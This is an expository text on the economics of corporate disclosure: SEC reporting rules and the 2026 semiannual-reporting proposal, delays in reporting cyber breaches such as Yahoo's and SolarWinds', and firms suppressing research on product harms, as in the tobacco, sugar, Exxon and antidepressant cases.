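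George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) compared New York Stock Exchange companies over the same years. About 62% of them had published their sales before the 1934 act required it. If investors badly needed this figure, the act should have had a larger effect on the shares of the other 38%. Benston found no such difference and concluded that the act had brought investors no measurable benefit. However, his comparison could detect only the effect of publishing sales. Both groups had to meet the act's other requirements, so any benefit that all companies shared would have canceled out.

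### Companies that a rule newly reached

In 1964 Congress extended the 1934 act's reporting requirements to larger companies whose shares traded "over the counter" (through dealers instead of on an exchange). Exchange-listed companies already had to comply, so *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), by Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, uses them as a benchmark. Between the law's first proposal and when it took effect, shares of the companies it affected most rose by 11.5% to 22.1% more than those of similar exchange-listed companies. They also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply.

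The smaller figure is more reliable, because unrelated news can move share prices over the long period between a proposal and a law. Neither figure measures the gain to society, since some of the shareholders' gain may have come at the expense of insiders, who found it harder to enrich themselves once the company had to publish its accounts.

A later rule was less successful. The OTC Bulletin Board was a quotation system for small companies, many of which did not report to the SEC. In 1999 it began removing companies that did not file SEC reports. *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) found that about three-quarters of the companies that had not been filing left the system instead of complying. Most moved to the Pink Sheets, a market with even lighter requirements. Their share prices fell and their shares became harder to trade.

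Shares became easier to trade both in companies that started filing and in those that had been filing all along. The existing filers had changed nothing, so their improvement suggests that investors trusted the whole market more once the non-filers had gone. But companies chose whether to comply, and those with the most to gain presumably did. The improvement among new filers therefore doesn't show what would have happened to the companies that left if they had filed.

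European evidence suggests that a rule's effect depends more on who enforces it than on how it is worded. In the 2000s the European Union adopted one directive against market abuse and another on company reporting, and member countries put them into national law at different times. *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (2016), by Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz, uses these differences in timing to estimate the directives' effects. Shares became significantly easier to trade after a country adopted the directives. The effect was stronger in countries that implemented them strictly and already had a tradition of strict securities regulation, so the directives widened the differences between countries that they were meant to narrow. Countries with strict regulators also tend to have better courts and more professional investors, so the study can't attribute the whole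 difference to enforcement.

### Crowding out and getting out

A mandate can reduce the information that companies volunteer. Take the firms from the earlier cost model, which are worth between zero and $100 million and must pay $10 million to prove their value. Without a mandate, the 20% of firms worth less than $20 million stay silent. Now suppose the law makes every firm publish a report, at no cost, that shows only whether it is worth more or less than $50 million. Nothing changes for firms in the lower half, but a firm in the upper half now loses less by staying silent, because investors already know it is worth at least $50 million. Firms worth between $50 million and $70 million therefore stay silent too, and investors pay $60 million for each of them. The silent share doubles to 40%. The firms save money on disclosure, but investors know less than before the mandate.

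Required reports can also make voluntary statements more useful, because investors can use them to check what managers said earlier. *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the SEC's proposal to make quarterly reports optional, cites a 2013 study of small companies by Lin Cheng and co-authors. The companies' shares became harder to trade after certain disclosures became voluntary, even though the companies continued to make them. If the information was much the same, investors probably worried that the companies would stop publishing it when they had bad news.

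Companies can also avoid a mandate altogether. A US company with few enough registered shareholders can "go dark", meaning it stops reporting to the SEC while its shares continue to trade among dealers. A 2008 study by Leuz and co-authors, cited by the SEC, found a surge in companies going dark after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act raised the cost of reporting. Their share prices fell sharply when they went dark. Many were in distress, so investors may have been reacting partly to what the decision revealed about the companies' prospects.

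### How strong is the case for mandates?

Christian Leuz and Peter Wysocki reviewed this literature in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* (2016). They concluded that evidence on the causal effects of disclosure rules was still relatively rare, and that there was hardly any on the effects across a whole market. This gap matters because the main economic argument for a mandate is that one company's figures help people value and run other companies. The usual research design, which compares companies covered by a rule with companies that aren't, can hide such benefits. If a rule cuts trading costs by 8% at the covered companies and by 5% at the others, the comparison will show an effect of only 3 percentage points.

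Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more skeptical. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandated disclosure mostly fails because people don't read the disclosures, often can't understand them and receive too many to keep up with. Lawmakers keep adding mandates because they are easy to pass and hard to oppose. Most of their examples involve ordinary people facing unfamiliar decisions, such as patients signing consent forms and borrowers choosing a mortgage. The argument applies less well to share prices, because a minority of diligent readers can move them. But professionals miss things too, as the muted reaction to Baxter's warning about its pumps shows. The argument also seems too strong for short, comparable disclosures such as the nutrition labels on salad dressing, which changed what people bought.

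### A proposal to report twice a year

The US is now considering a large reduction in mandatory reporting. On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-year report on a new Form 10-S. A company would choose by ticking a box on its annual report and could not switch until the next one (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). The new form would contain the same types of information as a quarterly report, and an accountant would still review it. A large company whose financial year ends in December could file its annual report around the start of March and then file no further accounts until early August. It would still have to report the usual events on Form 8-K.

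Quarterly reporting is newer than US securities law. The SEC began requiring quarterly sales figures from many companies in 1946 and dropped the requirement in 1953. It introduced brief half-year reports in 1955 and replaced them with the quarterly Form 10-Q in 1970.

The SEC argues that companies differ too much for one reporting schedule to suit them all. Investors in a biotechnology company with no sales care more about its drug trials than its quarterly accounts. Managers who report less often might also spend less time on paperwork and worry less about short-term results, and cheaper reporting might persuade more companies to list their shares. The number of US listed companies fell from more than 8,000 in 1996 to about 4,000 in 2024. But in its release, the SEC cites an estimate by Michael Ewens and co-authors that regulatory costs explain only about 7% of the fall in companies' likelihood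 of going public after 2000. Private financing has become much easier to find, and shorter reports to the SEC would not change that.

The agency estimates that three quarterly reports cost a company $330,000 a year and that one half-year report would cost $132,000, a saving of $198,000. A small rise in the return investors require could cancel out this saving. For example, a company that earns $20 million a year for shareholders who require a 10% return is worth roughly $200 million. Saving $198,000 a year adds about $2 million to its value, but if investors become nervous and require 10.1% instead, it loses about the same amount. At a company 100 times as large, an increase of 0.001 percentage points would cancel out the same saving.

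Smaller companies therefore have more reason to switch, and their quarterly reports also matter most. According to the SEC, large companies issue an earnings release with about 92% of their quarterly reports, compared with 56% for smaller companies. The SEC also cites research by Edward Li and K. Ramesh, which found that share prices react to a quarterly report only when no earnings announcement came first. If a large company switched, most of its news would still come out in the release, but when a company issues no release, investors get the news from the Form 10-Q. Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer expect many companies that switch to keep publishing quarterly figures, at least initially, with smaller ones more likely to stop.

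Unraveling may do little to make these companies keep reporting quarterly. A company that has always reported quarterly and suddenly skips a quarter looks as if it is hiding something. But if it chose a less frequent schedule months earlier, before it knew the results, it has an innocent explanation for its silence. The SEC expects investors to punish companies that report less often than investors want. It also concedes that managers may disclose less than would be best for investors, partly because they may want to conceal bad news and partly because they ignore how their figures benefit everyone else.

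### Evidence on reporting frequency

The United Kingdom made quarterly reporting compulsory in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shivaram Rajgopal studied both changes in a 2017 report for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. They found no significant effect on how much companies invested, which counts against the idea that quarterly reports make managers short-sighted. More analysts followed companies after the mandate began. Fewer than 10% of companies had stopped reporting quarterly by the end of 2015, and analyst coverage of those that stopped fell. But the British reports were much less detailed than the American quarterly report, Form 10-Q, and many contained no sales or earnings figures, so a change involving fuller reports could have larger effects in either direction.

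In Singapore, only companies worth more than S$75 million had to report quarterly. Peter Kajüter and co-authors (2019) compared companies just above this line with companies just below it, which should otherwise have been similar. Quarterly reporting reduced the value of the companies just above the line and brought no clear improvement in information, but it did not make them invest more short-sightedly. This is the best evidence for the SEC's proposal, but it covers only companies near the threshold, so it doesn't show how quarterly reporting affects large ones.

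Evidence from older American data is mixed. Renhui Fu and co-authors (2012) studied companies between 1951 and 1973, when US reporting went from annual or half-yearly to quarterly. They found that more frequent reports reduced information asymmetry and the cost of capital, even when the reports were mandatory. Marty Butler and co-authors (2007) found that share prices reflected earnings sooner at companies that moved to quarterly reports voluntarily, but not at those the SEC forced to. Arthur Kraft and co-authors (2018) found that companies invested considerably less when they reported more often. This finding, unlike the British and Singaporean results, supports the worry about short-term thinking.

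Robert Stoumbos (2023) found that information asymmetry among investors grows steadily between earnings announcements. Funds that can buy satellite pictures of a retailer's car parks need its quarterly accounts less than small shareholders do. When the top segment of Austria's stock exchange dropped its quarterly reporting mandate, only a few companies stopped reporting, but most left out the explanatory notes. Counting only the companies that stopped reporting would therefore understate how much information investors lost.

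### Objections and a wider rollback

Investors have mostly opposed the plan. MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* reports that 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters were against it as of August 8. The count comes from a tracker run by the accounting professor Tzachi Zach, who had to decide how to classify hedged or conditional letters. People who write to regulators are not a random sample, so the figure is better evidence of how strongly opponents feel than of how many people agree with them. A 2026 CFA Institute survey of 2,500 analysts, cited by XBRL US (2026), found smaller majorities, with 62% opposed to replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones and 70% opposed to letting companies choose. Companies, which pay for the reports, were more favorable. In a 2019 Nasdaq survey of 183 listed companies, 75% thought that they or their investors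 would benefit from reporting twice a year.

The objections are mainly about fairness and comparison. The Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). If one retailer reports every quarter and its rival every half-year, investors can't tell whether the rival's sales were strong throughout the half-year or only over the holidays. Shadow SEC (2026), a group that comments on the SEC's policies, prefers to keep the quarterly mandate but thinks letting companies choose their schedule is better than making them all report half-yearly.

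The proposal is part of a wider retreat from mandatory disclosure. The SEC opened a review of Regulation S-K in January 2026, and in May it proposed rescinding its 2024 climate disclosure rules, which had never taken effect. Other proposals from May would let more than 80% of public companies disclose less because of their size. In November it proposed letting companies detail pay for fewer executives and disclose fewer of their perks (Law360, *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*).

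The semiannual plan was still a proposal in late November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton published *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), in which four professors argue that the SEC has overstated the benefits and understated the harms. Very few people will decide whether to adopt the plan. Congress designed the SEC to have five members, but the shareholder advocate Behar points out in *A one-person quorum* (2026) that it has had only two since October 2. Under a rule the agency changed two days earlier, one of them can act alone if the other is disqualified from a matter.

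## How long do companies wait to report data breaches?

A company has to report its earnings eventually, but it may never have to reveal a data breach, in which intruders get into its computers and copy or destroy information. Intruders can go unnoticed for months. A company that has announced no breach may be secure, may have a breach it hasn't found, or may be hiding one. Investors can't tell which, and a secure company can't prove that nobody has broken in. The endowment model, in which investors can mistake a company's silence for ignorance, fits breaches better than it fits earnings forecasts.

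Suppose 50 out of 1,000 companies suffer a serious breach in a year, and each breach lowers the company's value by 4%. If no company announces anything, investors who know these odds will mark every company down by 0.2%. A breached company that discloses the breach loses the full 4%.

Every US state has a law requiring companies to notify people when certain personal data, such as their Social Security numbers, has been stolen. But these laws protect consumers, so a company whose product designs or merger plans are stolen may not have to tell anyone.

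### Attacks that outsiders discovered

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks companies disclosed with attacks they withheld but outsiders later revealed. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month a withheld attack was revealed, compared with 0.7% for a disclosed one. They concluded that managers withhold the more severe attacks. They also estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. By then, withholding the news does much less to protect the share price. If an attack would lower a company's value by 5%, investors' 40% suspicion has already lowered it by 2%, so disclosure lowers it by only the other 3%.

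The gap between 3.6% and 0.7% probably overstates how selective managers are. Investors may be punishing the concealment as well as the attack, and journalists and security researchers are more likely to uncover big attacks than small ones. Attacks that nobody uncovered are missing from the data, so the extent of withholding is unknown.

Delay also gives insiders time to sell. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before withheld attacks became public, and less where state law clearly required managers to report. Equifax, a credit bureau, took 40 days in 2017 to announce a breach that affected about 147 million people. Jun Ying, an executive who had worked out that Equifax had been breached, sold almost $1 million of shares before the announcement and later went to prison.

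### Yahoo's two thefts

Yahoo, the internet company, waited much longer. The SEC's 2018 settlement order and the company's own announcements give the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2014 | Yahoo's security team learns that Russian hackers have stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts. Senior managers and lawyers hear of it. |
| 2015 to mid-2016 | Yahoo's annual and quarterly reports describe breaches only as a risk. |
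| July 25, 2016 | Verizon agrees to buy Yahoo's main business for $4.83 billion. Yahoo states in the contract that it knows of no significant breach. |
| September 22, 2016 | Yahoo discloses the 2014 theft, from at least 500 million accounts. Its shares fall by about 3% the next day. |
| December 14, 2016 | Yahoo discloses a separate theft in 2013, from more than a billion accounts. |
| February 21, 2017 | Verizon gets $350 million off the price. |
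| October 3, 2017 | Verizon announces that the 2013 theft affected all three billion accounts. |
| April 24, 2018 | Altaba, the company left after the sale, agrees to pay the SEC $35 million without admitting or denying its findings. |

Yahoo did not tell investors about the 2014 data theft for 21 months. It said it learned of the 2013 theft only in November 2016, when law enforcement showed it some of the stolen data. In 2015, Yahoo was hiding one huge breach and apparently unaware of another, and investors could not have detected either from its reports. Yahoo also told investors a half-truth by describing breaches as something that might happen, since its managers knew that one already had.

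### The four-day deadline

Before 2023 the SEC had only issued guidance on how its general rules applied to cyberattacks. In July 2023 it adopted a specific rule, which took effect for most companies that December. A company must now report a material cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, rather than of discovering it. A company that discovers an intrusion on Monday, March 2, and decides on Monday, March 23, that it is material has until Friday, March 27, to report it.

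The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact or likely impact on the company. If the company doesn't yet know some of this, it files without it and amends the form within four business days of finding out. It can leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

The US Attorney General can delay a filing if disclosure would, in the Attorney General's judgment, pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, a second can add up to 30 more, and a third can add up to 60 in extraordinary cases involving national security. AT&T learned on April 19, 2024, that someone claimed to have copied its call records, and the Justice Department approved delays in May and June. AT&T filed on July 12, twelve weeks after learning of the claim, and disclosed that hackers had taken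 call and text records for nearly all its customers.

Most companies can take time to report a breach without a delay granted by the Attorney General. The SEC's rule requires them to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay", but it sets no deadline in days for that decision, and the SEC accepts that investigations take time. Managers also judge materiality themselves, including whether several small intrusions form one "series of related" incidents that is material as a whole. A company that fails to file on time can face SEC charges, but under the SEC's rules that failure alone is not securities fraud under Rule 10b-5.

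The 2023 rule also added Item 106 to Regulation S-K. It requires each annual report to describe how the company manages cybersecurity risks, what part the board and managers play, and whether such risks have materially affected the company. Haapamäki and Sihvonen, in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, studied 3,440 of these disclosures from 2024 and found that investors and analysts responded minimally. A company's history of breaches made no difference to how long, repetitive or specific its disclosure was. Vagueness may sometimes be prudent, since attackers could learn from the report too.

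### What companies filed

At first, companies reported too much. *Lessons Learned* (2025), by Debevoise, a law firm that tracks the filings, counts 26 companies that had used Item 1.05 by February 2025. Only seven identified a material impact in their first filing, and two more did so later. Companies apparently filed so that nobody could later accuse them of hiding something.

On May 21, 2024, the director of the SEC's corporation finance division encouraged companies to use Item 8.01, the voluntary "Other Events" item, instead of Item 1.05 for incidents they had found immaterial or had not yet assessed for materiality. SEC staff then sent 14 letters questioning companies' Item 1.05 filings. AT&T replied to its letter that an incident could be material without having any material impact to disclose, and the staff disagreed.

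| Companies reporting a cyber incident | Item 1.05 (mandatory) | Item 8.01 (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the May 2024 statement | 17 | 6 |
| From the statement to the end of 2024 | 9 | 28 |
| Two years from the statement | 29 | 50 |

The last row comes from American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, which used the same law firm's tracker in June 2026. If the counts are consistent, about 20 companies filed under the mandatory item from the start of 2025 and about 22 under the voluntary one. Companies therefore switched to voluntary filing abruptly, and have since used the two items about equally.

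Together, these are at most 79 companies in two years, or about 1% of US listed companies a year. That could mean that few attacks are material, or that companies rarely judge them to be. Companies seem to disproportionately report attacks that are hard to hide. About 65% of the first 26 companies disclosed a disruption to their operations, which customers and suppliers would often notice anyway. This fits the earlier estimate that managers speak up when investors are already suspicious. No company disclosed paying a ransom.

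Companies that filed under Item 1.05 usually did so quickly. The median time from detection to filing was 4.5 business days and the average was 7.9. These figures don't cover companies that never filed.

A better test compares breaches before and after the rule. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, finds that companies have become more likely to report a breach on Form 8-K, which is faster than the other ways breaches become public. As a result, they disclose breaches far sooner after discovering them. Their first filings are shorter and less specific than before, but more likely to discuss materiality and to lead to a follow-up.

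Share prices also react more to these forms than to other breach announcements, even after the thesis controls for the severity of the incident. The effect on prices probably varies across companies. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, examined 54 Item 1.05 filings by 36 companies. The shares fell by an average of 3.1% between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Shares of companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.5%, while shares of larger companies rose by 0.4%.

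Block did not adjust these returns for market-wide movements, and some of the 54 filings were probably amendments. He also sorted companies by their value at the time of the study, not before the attack. If a breach helped push a company's value below $2 billion, he counted that company as small, which makes small companies look more vulnerable than they are. Still, 7.5% is a large gap, and a manager who expects a fall like that has a strong incentive to judge an incident immaterial.

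### Penalties for playing down an attack

The SEC's main penalties have been for misleading statements that predate the rule. Many arose from an attack on SolarWinds, which makes software that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update, which SolarWinds sent to thousands of customers in 2020. In October 2024, four technology companies breached through the update settled charges that they had played down the breaches.

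| Company | Penalty | What the SEC found |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Described the risk of an attack as hypothetical after two intrusions |
| Avaya | $1 million | Reported access to a "limited number" of emails, but not to at least 145 files |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Described the intrusion and its risks only in generic terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | Left out what kind of code the hackers took and how many encrypted credentials they accessed |

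SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented from the settlements, arguing that the agency should treat hacked companies as victims of a crime. In December 2024 Flagstar, a bank, also agreed to pay about $3.5 million over misleading statements about a 2021 attack.

In its most ambitious case, the SEC sued SolarWinds itself and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that they had overstated the company's security and understated its known weaknesses. In July 2024 Judge Engelmayer, who had also handled the AT&T analyst case, dismissed most of the claims. He rejected the SEC's theory that weak cybersecurity breached the rules on internal accounting controls, which exist to keep financial figures accurate. A narrow set of fraud claims survived, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark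 SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025).

The SEC, SolarWinds and its CISO told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed on a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On November 20, the SEC instead dropped the case with prejudice, which means it cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as an exercise of discretion and does not explain what had changed.

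According to Debevoise, the SEC had brought no enforcement action under the new rule by February 2025. Companies therefore had little guidance on how long a delay would count as unreasonable.

### The campaign for repeal

Five banking trade groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05. They repeated that request in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a joint letter dated April 10, and also asked the agency to rescind Item 106.

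They object mainly to the timing. A company may have to announce an attack while it is still fighting it, which takes up its managers' time and tells other criminals that it is vulnerable. Early statements may prove wrong, and shareholders or insurers can then use them against the company. The groups consider the national-security delay too narrow and complicated to help much. Banks already face at least ten confidential federal reporting requirements for cyber incidents, so the government would still learn about attacks if Item 1.05 were repealed.

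Criminals have also used the rule to threaten companies. In November 2023 the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, had failed to report the breach, although the rule had not yet taken effect. Erez Liebermann, a partner at Debevoise, told American Banker that attackers cite the SEC's requirements in ransom negotiations, and that a filing gives them more leverage by confirming that the attack is material. His firm defends companies in such matters and helped prepare another letter seeking repeal.

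A newer argument is that AI could monitor SEC filings and immediately scan the systems of any company that reports an attack. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported mandatory incident reporting, replies that a filing doesn't have to reveal which weakness the attackers used or how they got in. American Banker also cites assessments from 2024 and January 2025 that AI had not transformed hacking, but models have improved too much since then for these to be reassuring. Dalton's point is stronger, although even a filing without technical details identifies a company that may be in trouble.

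Investors argue that they need to know about attacks to price shares, and that confidential reports to regulators don't help them. When the SEC proposed the rule in 2022, supporters including the California pension fund CalPERS complained that companies' existing disclosures were scattered and unpredictable. Dalton adds that without the rule, the market could not judge how well a company manages these risks over time.

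The banks answer that companies would still disclose material incidents voluntarily under Item 8.01, and cite the growth in voluntary filings. But that growth came after SEC staff told companies to use Item 8.01 for immaterial incidents, while a mandate still covered material ones, so it doesn't show what companies would do without a mandate. The banks also suggest that Regulation FD would ensure broad disclosure of material incidents, but it allows companies to stay silent. The period before 2023 is a better guide, and Yahoo waited 21 months to report a breach then.

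If the SEC keeps the rules, the groups want it to narrow the definition of an incident to one that materially disrupts a company's operations or is likely to. This would make reporting more predictable, but it could exclude data thefts like the 2014 Yahoo breach, during which the company's services kept running.

The banks' arguments are strongest for attacks still in progress, but allowing a longer delay, or making a delay simpler to obtain, would address much of that concern without letting companies stay silent indefinitely. The arguments are weakest outside banking, where many companies don't have to report an attack promptly to any regulator.

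Item 1.05 and Item 106 were both still in force in early December 2026, and the SEC had not proposed either of the repeals that the banks want. Uyeda has suggested simplifying Item 106, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*, but the SEC's November proposal on Regulation S-K covers only pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

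## Why do companies bury research on their products' harms, or never do it?

A manufacturer can choose whether to research its product's dangers, whereas no company chooses to have its data stolen. If the manufacturer does find that its product is dangerous, it may still be able to hide the result.

### Choosing not to know

Suppose a product is worth $100 to buyers if it is safe and $40 if it is harmful, and the two are equally likely. The firm can prove the result of a test, but not that it never ran one.

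If disclosure is voluntary and buyers expect the firm to test, they assume that silence means a bad result and pay $40. A firm that tests gets $100 half the time and $40 the other half, or $70 on average. That is $30 more than it would get without testing, so it will test if the test costs less than $30. If the law instead makes firms disclose every result, silence means that there was no test, and an untested product sells for its average value of $70. Testing also brings in $70 on average, so the firm has no reason to pay for it, and buyers end up knowing less than they would under voluntary disclosure.

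Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied this problem for free tests. When tests are costly, the outcome under voluntary disclosure also depends on what buyers expect. If buyers assume nobody tests, they pay $70 for a silent firm's product. A secret test then raises the price by $30 if the result is good and changes nothing if it is bad, so the firm gains only $15 on average. If a test costs between $15 and $30, the firm will therefore test only if buyers expect it to.

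Voluntary disclosure can lead firms to test too much. In this example, buyers take the product whatever the result, so a test only changes the price. But suppose the product costs $60 to make. A test now lets the firm avoid making a harmful product worth only $40, which saves $20 half the time, so the test is worth $10 to society. Under mandatory disclosure, the firm also gains $10 by testing. Under voluntary disclosure, it gains $20 if buyers expect a test, so it may pay for a test that costs more than the $10 it is worth to society. Shavell (1994) also concluded, in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, that voluntary disclosure leads to too much spending on information and that sellers should have to disclose.

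That conclusion changes if the firm can't capture the full benefit of its test. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that some customers value the product more than others, so a firm that charges everyone the same price leaves part of the benefit to them. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm required to disclose its results captures only half of the test's value to society, so it tests too little. Letting firms hide bad results makes testing more attractive, so either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can turn out better.

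Their model also explains why a firm can pass off a harmful product as untested, much as an informed firm can pass as uninformed in the endowment model. Suppose that, for the earlier product that costs nothing to make, half of all firms can test for $5 and the rest can't afford to. Out of 100 firms, 25 prove that their product is safe, 25 hide a harmful result and 50 never test. Buyers can't tell the harmful products from the untested ones, so they pay the average value of the two groups, $60, which is $20 too much for a harmful product and $10 too little for an untested one. If firms had to disclose their test results, none would test, and buyers would no longer learn about the 25 safe products.

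*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome when owners already know more than buyers before investigating. Managers who have read the first complaints about a product are in that position.

### What liability adds

Polinsky and Shavell find that the choice between the two rules is much the same if companies are liable only for carelessness. Careful companies pay nothing, so customers still bear the harm and still want to know about it. If a company must compensate customers for all harm, customers needn't consider the risk when they buy, and it doesn't matter which disclosure rule applies. The company has a reason to test because it pays for the injuries. It may also want to publicize bad news, so that customers take precautions such as keeping a heater away from the curtains.

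Real courts may award much higher damages if a company knew of the danger. Suppose a test result showing harm would eventually add $40 to the damages. If there is a 50% chance of that result, testing has an expected cost of $20, which cancels the whole gain from testing in the example with 100 firms.

A government can require companies to run tests, but it has to know which ones to require. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules made bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test for fire resistance, but not toxic smoke.

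### Tobacco research abroad

Tobacco companies did a lot of research but published it selectively. In 1970 a Philip Morris research executive recommended buying INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne, partly because the company could do work there that it was reluctant to do in the United States. Philip Morris bought the laboratory the following year through a Swiss subsidiary. In the 1980s INBIFO studied sidestream smoke, which comes off the burning tip of a cigarette and makes up most secondhand smoke. Suzaynn Schick and Stanton Glantz reviewed the unpublished results in *Philip Morris Toxicological Experiments with Fresh Sidestream Smoke* (2005). Gram for gram, inhaled sidestream smoke was about four times as toxic as the smoke that smokers draw in.

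Philip Morris also employed Victor DeNoble, who found in the early 1980s that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, a standard sign that a drug is addictive. The company made him withdraw a paper on this in 1983 and closed his laboratory the next year. He told Congress about this in April 1994, two weeks after the heads of seven tobacco companies had testified that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Lawsuits by US states later forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, which let Schick and Glantz read the German results.

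The choice of Cologne suggests that the company wanted the knowledge without the legal exposure. In the simple model, a firm chooses only whether to test, but a real firm can also choose where to keep the results and who has access to them.

### The sugar study that lost its funding

A sponsor can also stop a study after seeing the early results. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) reconstructs such a case from internal documents. In 1968 the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry body, began paying W.F.R. Pover of the University of Birmingham to compare the effects of sugar and starch on rats. It gave him $29,304 over 27 months for the study, which it called Project 259.

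By September 1969 the foundation knew that the urine of sugar-fed rats contained less of a substance that inhibits beta-glucuronidase, an enzyme other researchers had linked to bladder cancer. In August 1970 Pover reported that rats raised without gut bacteria had sharply lower triglycerides, a type of blood fat, when they ate a lot of sugar. He needed about 12 more weeks of funding to test whether triglycerides rose once the same rats had bacteria. A rise would prove that the bacteria were involved in turning sugar into blood fat. In September a foundation executive rated the project's value as "nil", and the foundation did not extend it. Kearns and colleagues found no published results.

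The foundation had reason to worry about a link to cancer. Under a 1958 law, a food that caused cancer in animals could lose its official status as safe. Cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar, lost that status in October 1969 because of bladder tumors in rats.

The Sugar Association, a US trade group, replied that the study ended because it was late, over budget and caught up in a reorganization. Its president told Carey (2017), in *Sugar industry withheld possible evidence of cancer link 50 years ago*, that the project had passed to the British Nutrition Foundation, which never completed it. She also pointed out that the researchers' funders included a prominent critic of sugar.

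The sponsors clearly knew how the results were heading when they stopped paying, but Kearns and colleagues cite no document that gives this as the reason. They also accept that Pover may have finished the work and found it unpublishable. An enzyme in rat urine is weak evidence about human health. But the case shows how easily a sponsor can stay ignorant, since these sponsors had a suggestive result and were 12 weeks of work away from a much firmer one.

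### Exxon published much of its science

Exxon, often mentioned alongside the tobacco companies, buried less of its research than they did. In 2015 journalists uncovered internal documents in which its scientists had warned managers about global warming since 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares 16 temperature projections from 12 documents written between 1977 and 2003 with what happened. The average projected warming was 0.20°C a decade, almost the same as in projections by academic and government scientists.

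Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if its difference from the observed warming was not statistically significant. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed this test. Some documents gave several scenarios for future emissions, and counting each set of scenarios once raises the figure to ten out of 12 (83%). Wide error margins made the test easier to pass, but the company's own models also did well on a separate measure of how closely they tracked temperatures.

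Five of the 12 documents were papers in the scientific literature, which anyone could read. But in a statement to the general public in 2000, the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions, and his successor called climate models "not competent" in 2013. An Exxon spokesman replied to the study that the company's understanding had developed along with that of the broader scientific community. Supran and colleagues found largely the same thing, but it is a poor defense of executives who told the public that the science was too uncertain to rely on.

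Exxon therefore had little private information about the climate itself, but most people didn't know that its own scientists agreed with the academics. An admission from an oil company would have been unusually credible because it was against the company's interest. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so they aren't neutral, but anyone can check their temperature comparison against the public documents.

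The Supreme Court may stop these lawsuits. On October 5, 2026, it heard Exxon and Suncor's attempt to block one brought by the city and county of Boulder (described in CBS News, 2026, *Supreme Court to weigh energy companies' bid to end Boulder climate-change lawsuit*). The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar cases go ahead (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*).

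### Counting the missing drug trials

Cases like these come to light because somebody sues or leaks, so we can't use them to estimate how often companies bury research. Drug trials are an exception, because a company that wants to sell a new drug in the US must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial results, including the bad ones. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and four co-authors used the FDA's files to check which of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, had been published in medical journals.

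| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 antidepressant trials that were published, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered only 51% of all the trials, published or not, to be positive. The drugs did beat placebos overall, but the journals made their average effect look about a third larger than it was. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of this was due to companies withholding results rather than editors rejecting dull papers. Editors are a less likely explanation for the 11 trials that were published as successes although the FDA had not considered them positive.

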